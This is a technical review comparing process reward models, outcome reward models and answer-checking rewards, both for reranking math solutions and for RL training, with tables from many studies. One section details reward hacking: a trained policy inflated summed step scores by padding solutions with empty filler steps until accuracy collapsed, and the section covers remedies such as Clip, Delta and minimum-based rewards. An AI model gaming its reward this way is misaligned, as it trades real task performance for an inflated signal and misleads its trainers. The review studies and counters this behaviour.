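A reranker is used on problems whose answers nobody has checked. The alternatives, majority voting and ORMs, are often wrong, so even an unreliable PRM can be valuable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the PRM in the OpenAI study improved performance by about 8% relative to the ORM, equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training compute. That estimate depends entirely on the ORM baseline.

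Training problems often come with an answer key, so the alternative to a PRM is a verifiable reward that is nearly always right about the final answer. Suppose a policy solves 40% of problems of some kind, and a PRM accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Picking at random among the accepted solutions raises accuracy from 40% to 73%, a large reranking gain. Used in training, the same PRM rewards a fifth of the wrong solutions and fails to reward a fifth of the right ones, whereas the answer key makes almost none of these mistakes.

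When training combines a PRM's reward with a reward from an answer key, the PRM's estimate of whether the final answer is right adds no information, because the key already settles that. Zhang and colleagues found signs that several published PRMs improved reranking largely by judging the final answer. To the extent that they did, those gains won't carry over to training that already uses verifiable rewards.

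A PRM can still help in training where checking answers against a key gives too little information. The check does not identify which step went wrong, and it gives no useful signal when all the sampled solutions to a problem succeed or all fail. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no right answer, but a PRM could still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. This is the same low-variance problem as before. A reward of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the variance is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.01 at p = 1%. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, some learned reward models with a wider spread of rewards even outperformed the true reward during the first few passes through the data.

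Checking answers against a key also rewards right answers that rest on faulty steps, which were common among solutions to olympiad problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Training with a PRM that discouraged such steps might produce sounder reasoning, but final-answer accuracy would not fully reflect the improvement. For tasks without an answer key, such as writing proofs in ordinary prose, the alternatives to a PRM are again other learned judges, so the comparison is much more like the one in reranking.

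### Whether step labels carry more information

The usual argument for step labels in training is that a single verdict on a long solution does not show which steps deserve credit. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether this makes outcome labels fundamentally harder to learn from. They compare two fixed datasets of solutions, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the total reward.

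Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each solution, best match the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards. For any new policy, the error in its estimated performance is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of the new policy's probability of taking a step to the data-collecting policy's probability of taking it in the same situation.

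Surprisingly, the data need to cover only individual steps, not entire solutions, which can be exponentially harder to cover. Large errors on a solution's steps could cancel out, so that the total looks right. But Jia and colleagues point out that many solutions can pass through the same situation. If the errors before that point varied widely, they could not cancel the errors after it every time, and the mismatch would show up in the totals. They conclude that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than step labels, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Any gap between the two that researchers observe in practice would then probably come from their algorithms.

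This result depends on several assumptions:

- The data are fixed in advance, so the policy does not collect new solutions as it learns.
- The set of candidate reward functions includes the true one.
- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- Different solutions pass through the same situations often enough for C to be small.

The last assumption is hard to meet for language models. If the "situation" is all the text written so far, two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps, C is 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem still bounds the error, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Step labels have the same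 problem, because the standard guarantees for them also depend on C.

Polynomial factors can also be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out exactly how much more data outcome labels require than step labels. In the worst case, if solutions have H steps, reaching a given accuracy takes about H times as many solutions with outcome labels, or ten times as many for ten steps, and no algorithm can avoid this.

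The assumption that outcomes are sums is even more important. A mathematical solution fails if any step fails, so its outcome is more like the product of the step rewards than their sum. For such outcomes, Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcome labels can require on the order of 2^H solutions of H steps each, even with good coverage. For example, if a combination lock has 20 steps with two options each, and only one sequence opens it, random attempts succeed about once in a million. Almost every outcome label is a zero and provides almost no information, whereas labels on every step would reveal the whole combination after one attempt.

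Real policies rarely start by guessing at random. A policy that already solves 30% of its training problems gets plenty of informative outcomes, and when an answer key exists, sampling more solutions provides more. So the theory supports step labels mainly for long problems that the policy almost never solves, and much less for problems it can already solve some of the time.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that collect new data as they learn. Outcome feedback is again enough under a suitable coverage condition, and the number of samples needed grows with the cube of the number of steps. But they also construct a two-step problem where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward function parameters when learning from outcomes, and only polynomially when learning from step rewards. They also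 show that fitting a reward model first and then optimising against it can fail completely, because the policy may stay in a region where new attempts never reveal the reward model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward model and the policy's value estimates together. Their analysis concerns reward models learned from outcomes, but a PRM that stays fixed throughout training carries a similar risk.

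A reward can also train a policy badly by using step-level information in the wrong form. Labels made by sampling completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, estimate a step's value, which is the chance of success after taking it. Jia and colleagues prove that using these values directly as step rewards can make the wrong policy optimal. Using advantages, which measure how much each step changes the chance of success, preserves the best policy.

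Suppose a problem can be started with algebra or geometry, and the model that completes the solutions picks each equally often. When it starts with algebra, it succeeds only 10% of the time, although one particular next step guarantees success. When it starts with geometry, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever step it takes next. Its overall success rate is therefore 35%.

| Route | Actual chance of success | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
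|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, then the right next step | 100% | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 |
| Geometry, then any next step | 60% | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

A policy trained on the values would learn to choose geometry and lose 40 points of accuracy. The advantages add up to the final chance of success minus the 35% at the start, so they favour algebra. A reranker that used only the last step's value would also choose correctly, because the successful algebraic solution ends at 1.00 and the geometric one at 0.60.

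## What did the first studies that tried both uses find?

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups used reward models both to rerank answers and to train a policy. Both uses usually raised accuracy, but reranking raised it more. The gains from training were smaller, and sometimes disappeared, when researchers compared them with training that only checked final answers.

### Answers and reasoning on grade-school problems

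Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, worked with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's worked solutions. They then trained it further by expert iteration, and chose the solutions for the policy to imitate in three ways:

- **Answer check:** keep a random solution that reaches the right final answer.
- **ORM:** keep whichever of 96 full solutions the ORM scores highest.
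- **PRM:** build the solution from the candidate steps that the PRM scores highest.

The table gives the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The last column uses a vote among 96 solutions, each weighted by its score from the reward model named in brackets.

| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% (PRM) |
| Then trained with the answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% (ORM) |
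| Then trained with the ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% (ORM) |
| Then trained with the PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% (PRM) |

Reranking with the PRM removed about two thirds of the fine-tuned policy's wrong answers, while training with it removed about a sixth. When each policy gave one answer, PRM training did only 0.6 points better than training with the answer check and 3.2 points worse than ORM training. The 3.2-point gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the search methods also differed. The ORM was used to select whole solutions, and the PRM was used to select single steps.

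The team also measured reasoning error, the share of solutions with correct final answers in which annotators found at least one wrong step. The fine-tuned policy had a reasoning error of 11.4% with majority voting and 3.5% with PRM reranking. Training with the PRM and then reranking gave 3.8%, so training brought no further gain in reasoning. The study does not report reasoning error for the trained policies' single answers, so it does not show how training alone affected reasoning.

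The best evidence that training improved reasoning comes from a policy that had seen only five worked solutions, given as examples in its prompt. After training with the answer check, 12.4% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, even with ORM reranking, compared with 5.5% after training with an ORM. One solution from the answer-checked policy reached the right total in a calculation about face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". But annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error. If both had to object, the figures would be 2.1% for the answer check and 2.6% for the ORM. If one objection was enough, they would be 22.8% and 8.4%.

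An ORM could improve reasoning because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions partway through a solution agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The PRM also started from the ORM's weights, so the two had a lot in common. Uesato and colleagues warn that the ORM's agreement with step labels may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

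The way the team chose a training round makes the trained policies look slightly better than they are. The team ran five rounds and kept the one with the lowest error on the test set, measured with the weighted vote where a reward model was available. This favours the reranked results, and the chosen round may not have been the best one for single answers.

Keeping the reward model at answer time also allowed the system to decline problems with low scores. When the fine-tuned policy, reranked by the PRM, declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

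### Step rewards against outcome rewards

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and gave it a reward at the end of every step. Their main policy was Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which they first fine-tuned on MetaMATH, a large set of reworded and expanded problems. They built the PRM and the ORM from the same base model.

With greedy decoding, the policy solved 77.9% of GSM8K and 28.6% of MATH before reinforcement learning. PPO on the ORM's scores raised this to 81.8% and 31.3%, and PPO on the PRM's scores raised it to 84.1% and 33.0%. Fine-tuning the policy on its own correct solutions helped less, reaching 79.0% and 29.9%. The three methods ranked in the same order on LLaMA2-7B, an older and weaker model.

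When the two reward models reranked 256 answers from the untrained Mistral policy, the PRM led the ORM by 0.9 points on both GSM8K and MATH. Its lead was somewhat larger when the models were used for training, at 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The reranking lead was also wider with bigger models. On MATH500, a 34-billion-parameter PRM beat its ORM counterpart by 4.1 points when choosing among answers from LLaMA2-70B. Wang and colleagues also found that 70-billion-parameter reward models became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, while 7-billion-parameter models, the size they used to train their policies, tended to become less accurate.

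*WizardMath* (2023), from a group at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, reports a similar pattern for a stronger Mistral-7B policy. GPT-4 labeled the steps used to train its PRM. Although the paper calls its method step-by-step PPO, the policy received one reward per solution, based on the lowest step score. Training with the PRM alone raised accuracy on MATH from 48.1% to 52.7%, compared with 49.6% for training with an ORM. Part of this lead may reflect the quality of GPT-4's labels, because PRMs trained on PRM800K and on *Math-Shepherd*'s data beat the same ORM by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. Neither *Math-Shepherd* nor *WizardMath* gives error bars for its training results, and differences this small could change from run to run.

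*DeepSeekMath* compared process and outcome supervision under GRPO, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Process supervision did better on two benchmarks, though the paper shows this only as curves. The outcome rewards also came from a learned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether scoring steps works better than checking the final answer directly. GRPO also outperformed a method that repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on its latest correct answers. But that method treats all correct answers alike and never penalises wrong ones, so the difference may be due to the algorithm rather than the reward.

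An earlier, smaller experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using a PRM or an ORM with 300 million parameters. Both reward models were trained on PRM800K, the human step labels OpenAI used for its reranking result. The researchers combined the PRM's step scores into one reward at the end of the solution. Using the highest step score raised GSM8K accuracy by a third in relative terms, and using the product of the scores also raised it, but every PRM version lowered accuracy on MATH. The ORM improved accuracy on MATH but lowered it on GSM8K.

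Rewarding the average or the lowest step score made the policy worse on both tests. *WizardMath* trained successfully on the lowest step score, including with a PRM built on PRM800K, so neither that scoring rule nor the PRM800K labels alone can explain the failure. Pan and colleagues suspect that their PRM was too small to judge difficult mathematics. Their policy was also very weak. Some versions solved under 3% of the problems in either test, so a large relative change could be a small absolute one.

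### Learned rewards when answers can be checked

*Math-Shepherd* and *WizardMath* showed that training a policy with a PRM worked better than training it with an ORM. Neither paper ran PPO with a verifiable reward, so their results don't show whether either reward model was worth using on problems with an answer key. In late 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding a PRM to a verifiable reward could even harm training.

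Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, had already made this comparison with an ORM. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, using an answer check either alone or with guidance from the ORM. When the ORM reranked 96 answers from the fine-tuned policies, it beat majority voting by 7 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger.

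ORM guidance added little in training. With PPO, it raised the smaller model's single-answer accuracy from 44% to 46% and left the larger model's at 51%. With expert iteration, it didn't change either model's accuracy. It did let the policies reach their final accuracy with fewer samples. When training started from the pretrained models, without fine-tuning on worked solutions, ORM guidance lowered GSM8K accuracy under PPO by about 3 points. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it changed accuracy by no more than a point.

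Havrilla and colleagues did not train a PRM, but they tried three kinds of step-level feedback. One used their ORM, which could estimate the chance of success from a partial solution, to reward each step. This worked no better than a single ORM reward at the end. Another rewarded steps that matched a reference solution. This worked slightly worse than the answer check alone, perhaps because it discouraged other valid solutions.

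The researchers also labeled steps by sampling completions, much as in *Math-Shepherd*. They marked a step "good" if at least half the completions succeeded and "bad" otherwise, then trained a policy to write steps that matched a given mark. When generating answers, they always gave it the "good" mark. These policies scored 45% and 51%, below the 48% and 53% from expert iteration without step labels. The policy often wrote valid steps after a "bad" mark, which suggests that it never learned what the marks meant.

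An answer check was a harder baseline to beat in the DeepMind study too. PRM training improved on it by 0.6 points and ORM training by 3.8, far less than the same reward models added in reranking.

### Results outside mathematics

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on mathematics, programming and science questions. Their PRM learned from step labels only for mathematics, and for everything else it had the same final labels as the ORM. When choosing among 64 answers, the PRM was consistently better than the ORM on MATH500. On the programming test LiveCodeBench and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the result depended on the size of the reward model. The 9-billion-parameter PRM beat its ORM on programming and lost on science, and the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse.

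Because of this inconsistency, the team used only ORMs in reinforcement learning. The study therefore did not measure the gain from training with a PRM, so readers cannot pair its PRM reranking results with its training results to compare the two uses.

The study directly compares the two uses for ORMs. PPO training of a 9-billion-parameter policy, with the larger ORM and 16 sampled responses per problem, raised average accuracy on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K from 45.6% to 49.6%. Four responses per problem were enough for most of that gain. Best-of-N with the same reward models improved accuracy considerably more, and kept improving with larger N, while the gains from training levelled off. During training, the reward continued to rise after accuracy had stopped improving on most of the reasoning tests.

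Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter ORM, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one. They suggest that errors in the reward model may limit what a policy can learn from it.

The team tested the reward models on unfamiliar text by reranking answers from another company's model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. The PRM generally held up better than the ORM on mathematics, but the smaller PRM did poorly on GPQA. Llama3-8B-Instruct is only a rough substitute for a policy trained on the reward model's own scores.

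### The gains side by side

The next table shows all results converted to accuracy, with gains over a single answer from the untrained policy in brackets. It omits *DeepSeekMath* and the study by Hou and colleagues because neither reports a matching pair of figures.

| Study and test | Reward model | One answer, untrained | Reranked | Reranking gain over majority voting | One answer, trained | Training gain over another reward |
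|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | PRM | 58.9% | 85.9% (+27.0) | +8.2 | 65.6% (+6.7) | +0.6 over answer check |
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | ORM | 58.9% | 85.2% (+26.3) | +7.5 | 68.8% (+9.9) | +3.8 over answer check |
| *Math-Shepherd*, GSM8K | PRM | 77.9% | 87.1% (+9.2) | +3.2 | 84.1% (+6.2) | +2.3 over ORM |
| *Math-Shepherd*, MATH | PRM | 28.6% | 37.3% (+8.7) | +2.2 | 33.0% (+4.4) | +1.7 over ORM |
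| *WizardMath*, GSM8K | PRM | 82.8% | 93.9% (+11.1) | +3.2 | 87.2% (+4.4) | +2.6 over ORM |
| *WizardMath*, MATH | PRM | 48.1% | 61.7% (+13.6) | +4.2 | 52.7% (+4.6) | +3.1 over ORM |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B, GSM8K | ORM | 41% | 54% (+13) | +7 | 46% (+5) | +2 over answer check |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 13B, GSM8K | ORM | 48% | 68% (+20) | +15 | 51% (+3) | 0 over answer check |

In every row, reranking gains more over a single answer than training does. But the reranked figures use 96 or 256 answers to each problem, while the trained policies give one. Reranking has to generate and score all those answers every time somebody asks a question. Training also takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each question.

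The reranking gain shrinks by more than half in most rows when measured against majority voting, and so does the training gain when measured against another reward. The two columns are still not directly comparable, because the training baselines use correct answers and majority voting does not.

The gain from reranking depends partly on the choice of single-answer baseline. Before any fine-tuning, the DeepMind model gave a wrong answer 54.3% of the time with greedy decoding and 77.7% of the time when it sampled one answer at random. ORM reranking reduced the error to 27.8%, a gain of 27 points over greedy decoding or 50 over a random sample. The MATH row for *Math-Shepherd* also mixes two tests, because Wang and colleagues reranked answers on MATH500 but measured single answers on the full test set.

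A later study, *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), used reranking as the training method, which makes the two uses easier to compare. The step labels for its PRM fall between the soft and hard labels of *Math-Shepherd*. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 16 solutions from the MetaMATH-tuned Mistral-7B and fine-tuned the policy on the one their PRM rated highest. This raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 32.5%. When a smaller PRM of the same kind reranked 16 answers to each MATH500 problem, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 38.9%.

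Training the policy thus gave roughly two fifths of the gain from reranking, even though it used a larger PRM. A reranker scores actual attempts at the new problem, whereas a policy has to generalise from highly rated solutions to old ones. This generalisation was difficult, and training on problems from GSM8K and MATH alone gave limited improvement on the tests, apparently because the policy had already seen those problems during fine-tuning. The researchers therefore added 12,500 new problems.

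All these policies were also weak by current standards, and they wrote short solutions. *Math-Shepherd* capped text at 512 tokens, and the DeepMind policy stopped after 15 steps during training with the PRM. By late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, according to the comparison in *WizardMath*. The sizes of the early gains are therefore weak evidence of how much PRMs would help models that write far longer solutions and rarely fail these tests.

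### Did the gains add up?

If the gains from reranking and training were independent, training would add as many points with reranking as with a single answer. The table shows how many points training added for each way of choosing the answer, using the same reward models as before.

| Study and test | One answer | Majority vote | Reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, PRM, GSM8K | +6.7 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
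| Uesato and colleagues, ORM, GSM8K | +9.9 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, GSM8K | +6.2 | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, MATH | +4.4 | +7.2 | +3.8 |
| *WizardMath*, GSM8K | +4.4 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| *WizardMath*, MATH | +4.6 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B, GSM8K | +5 | +4 | +5 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 13B, GSM8K | +3 | +2 | −1 |

On GSM8K, the gains from reranking and training mostly overlapped. No more than a third of the training gain remained after reranking, except with Havrilla and colleagues' smaller model. On MATH, between two thirds and nearly all of the training gain remained.

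Some of the overlap on GSM8K arises because reranking already left few errors for training to remove. This seems to explain most of the overlap in *WizardMath*, where training removed 26% of errors in single answers and 21% of errors after reranking. It doesn't explain the overlap in *Math-Shepherd*, where the shares were 28% and 10%, or for the DeepMind PRM, where they were 16% and 9%.

A more general reason is that both methods rely on solutions the policy can already write. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but left pass@K unchanged, so the policy gave right answers more often without solving more problems in K attempts. Havrilla and colleagues also found that training improved single answers much more than it widened the range of problems a policy could solve in 96 attempts. If training doesn't widen that range, it would add nothing when a perfect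 reranker picks the answer. Real rerankers make mistakes, so training can still help by making right answers more common among the candidates. The rerankers were much further from perfect on MATH than on GSM8K, which may be why more of the gain from training remained on MATH.

Wang and colleagues call the two uses complementary, and accuracy on MATH rose when they combined them. But after they trained the policy, choosing answers with the PRM went from 2.2 points better than majority voting on MATH500 to 1.2 points worse. On GSM8K, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

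The policy could instead have learned to produce errors that this particular PRM misses. That is less likely to explain the whole decline, because the ORM also went from beating majority voting on MATH500 by 1.3 points to losing by 1.0, even though the policy had never trained on the ORM's scores. In *WizardMath*, the PRM remained useful after training, and its lead over majority voting on MATH grew from 4.2 to 5.4 points.

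One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new solutions. *DeepSeekMath* did this between rounds of reinforcement learning, mixing in 10% of the older data, and accuracy improved significantly, especially in the first round. Uesato and colleagues had tried retraining in preliminary experiments with their fine-tuned policy, but it made no significant difference, so they kept the reward model fixed.

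## Why does adding up step scores invite reward hacking, and do other formulas prevent it?

A policy trained on summed step scores can raise its return by writing more steps. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, each PRM score had a weight of 1 and a right final answer was worth 5. With these weights, a policy that solves a problem in five sound steps scoring 0.95 each would get a return of 5 × 0.95 + 5 = 9.75. If it instead wrote sixty filler steps scoring only 0.2 each and then gave a wrong answer, it would get a higher return of 60 × 0.2 = 12.

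A larger reward for right answers only raises the break-even point. With a weight of 5, the failing policy needs 49 filler steps to earn the higher return, and with a weight of 50 it needs 274. A policy could also solve the problem and then add the filler, for a return of 21.75. So the formula doesn't force accuracy down, but it does make padding a more reliable source of reward than solving problems.

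### How a policy exploited the sum

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba. They built the PRM from the same model, using hard step labels from sampled completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The table shows accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding and with one randomly sampled answer.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
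| Right answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Right answer + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Right answer + raw PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Right answer + normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Right answer + normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Right answer + PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Right answer + PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
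| Right answer + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because the answer check already provided any information it could add. Training on raw scores from the process reward model cut greedy accuracy to less than half the untrained policy's within one pass through the training data, despite a KL penalty. Solutions grew longer and their steps grew shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji.

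In one sample, the policy has to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Plug numbers into formula", which contain no calculation but score between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later it writes "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which score 0.12 and 0.13. The total return is 146.42, and a right answer could have added at most 5 of that.

This sample shows two faults. The PRM gives high scores to empty planning steps, which a better PRM might correct. The policy also gains reward by writing "Step nothing", even though the PRM gives that step a low score, because any score above zero adds to the sum.

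To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded a model's solution to a word problem. Adding nonsense steps at the end, or repeating a step in the middle, raised the summed return far above the original's. They also tried two common remedies, penalising each step and dividing the rewards by the number of steps. The padded versions still had much higher returns under the penalty, and with enough repetitions of the last sentence, both remedies favoured the padded solution.

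The normalised scores in the table follow the method of *DeepSeekMath*. This removes the reward for an average step, but a policy can still gain by adding steps that score above the average. In these runs, normalisation only delayed the damage, and accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the total from growing with the number of steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

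clipped reward = min( r_k − η, 0 )

Steps that score above η get a reward of 0, and steps that score below it get a negative reward. With η at 0.9, the five sound steps from the opening example get 0, so the honest solution's total is 5. Each filler step gets −0.7, so the sixty filler steps total −42. The process rewards can no longer raise a solution's total above the reward for its answer.

Clip leaves a milder, opposite incentive to write fewer steps. If a difficult but necessary step scores 0.6, the policy loses 0.3 by writing it, so it might earn more reward by skipping the step or merging it with another.

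Delta works on the differences between neighbouring scores. For a solution with K steps, the reward for step k is

- r_k − r_{k+1}, for every step before the last two
- r_{K−1}, for the second-to-last step
- 0, for the last step, which the answer check already covers

Adding these rewards from step k onward gives

(r_k − r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} − r_{k+2}) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r_k

Every score after r_k appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the later scores cancel, as in any telescoping sum. The return for a step is therefore its own PRM score plus the reward for the final answer. In the opening example, the first step of the honest solution has a return of 5.95, and the first filler step has a return of 0.2.

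Delta therefore has the same effect as setting the discount factor to 0 for the PRM's scores and leaving it at 1 for the answer. A step gets credit for improving later steps only through the final answer. Each step still earns its own score, so at any point the PRM's scores favor an empty step that scores 0.97 over a useful one that scores 0.80. The gain from choosing the empty step is small next to the 5 points for a right answer, and the policy cannot increase it by repetition.

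The two methods also work together. Clipping first and then taking differences gives each step a return of min(r_k − η, 0) plus the answer reward, so the PRM's only effect is to lower the return of bad steps.

### How much the repaired scores added

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but improved only slightly on training with right answers alone. In the table, the two combined are 0.86 points ahead of that baseline with greedy decoding. On a test of 5,000 problems, the sampling error of an accuracy near 31% is about 0.65 points, so this difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

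Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the clipped and differenced PRM scores changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, averaging +0.36. Sampled accuracy rose in every case, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The share of problems that a policy solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point. The scores seem to have made the policies slightly more consistent without enabling them to solve a wider range of problems.

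The study is often cited as evidence that good rerankers can be bad training rewards, and its abstract refers to the "strong inference-time performances" of learned reward models. But Gao and colleagues did not report a best-of-N test of the PRM they trained. Other groups had shown that PRMs built by the *Math-Shepherd* method can rerank well, which makes the claim plausible. The experiment cannot show how well this particular PRM reranks answers, or whether the policy would have taken longer to exploit a stronger one.

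### Crediting the worst step

A reranker that scores each solution by its minimum step score avoids this problem, because an extra step cannot raise the minimum. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identified the mismatch between reranking by the minimum and training on the sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the minimum step score instead.

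In an earlier blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained why they preferred the minimum to the product, another common reranking rule. The product does not work with negative scores, which their PRM produces, and it shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

To turn the minimum into a return for each step, let w be the worst step in the solution. PURE sets

- G_k = r_w, for the worst step and every step before it
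- G_k = 0, for every step after it

The steps before the worst one are penalized too, because they led the policy to it. Later steps receive no reward or penalty because they could not have changed the minimum score.

Standard training code adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues transform the scores in such a way that their sum comes out close to the minimum:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / [ exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_K/T) ]

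The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1. Lower scores get larger weights, and the temperature T controls how much larger. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and keeps its score, while every other step's reward goes to zero. Adding up the transformed rewards from step k onward then gives r_w if k is at or before the worst step and 0 if k is after it, as required.

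Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution from their training. The first three steps are a plan, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. The table shows the PRM's scores and the returns calculated from them, before subtracting any baseline. The last column uses T = 0.1, the value they used in training.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Exact minimum | Softmax, T = 0.1 |
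|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

With the summed return, the optimiser makes the planning steps more likely and every step of the actual solution less likely, including step 4, which scored 0.90. A policy trained this way learns to plan without ever calculating. Giving wrong steps negative scores therefore doesn't prevent hacking, because the policy can collect the positive scores and stop before the steps it might get wrong.

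Training with the minimum makes the whole solution up to step 7 less likely, much as an answer check would for a wrong answer. This is safer, but it loses much of the detail that makes a PRM attractive, because the flawless step 3 gets the same return as the faulty step 5. In the paper's illustration, which uses T = 1, the first wrong step gets the largest penalty, but this difference almost disappears at the training temperature.

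### PURE's reranking and training results

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K's human labels. They tested it as a reranker on 1,024 solutions per problem that another group had sampled from DeepSeek-7B, and they combined its step scores with the same softmax formula. Reranking reached 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting and 42.4% for a single sample. On GSM8K, it reached 91.6%, compared with 89.7% for majority voting. The PRM also scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a good result for finding errors by the standards of early 2025.

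They trained on about 8,000 MATH problems and compared three rewards. One came only from the PRM and another only from checking final answers. The third combined the two, but had answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table shows average single-answer accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Untrained | PRM only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
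| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone thus did about as well as training with answer checks, without using any answers, and reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in around 30% of the training steps. The PRM still relied on human help, though. PRM800K covers most of MATH, so annotators had probably marked solutions to many of the problems the policy trained on.

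On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of the combined reward's 5-point lead come from one of the five tests, AMC23, a set of problems from an American school competition. The score there rose from 60.0% with the verifiable reward to 82.5% with both rewards. Judging from the scores, the set has 40 problems, so the number of right answers rose from 24 to 33. On the other four tests, the averages are 45.3% for the verifiable reward, 45.4% for the PRM and 46.0% for both. The combined reward's lead on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller, at 3.8 points, but more convincing, because it appears on four of the five tests.

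Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, out of copies of the policy saved every 50 steps. This favours any method whose accuracy peaks and then falls, as it did when they trained with the PRM alone.

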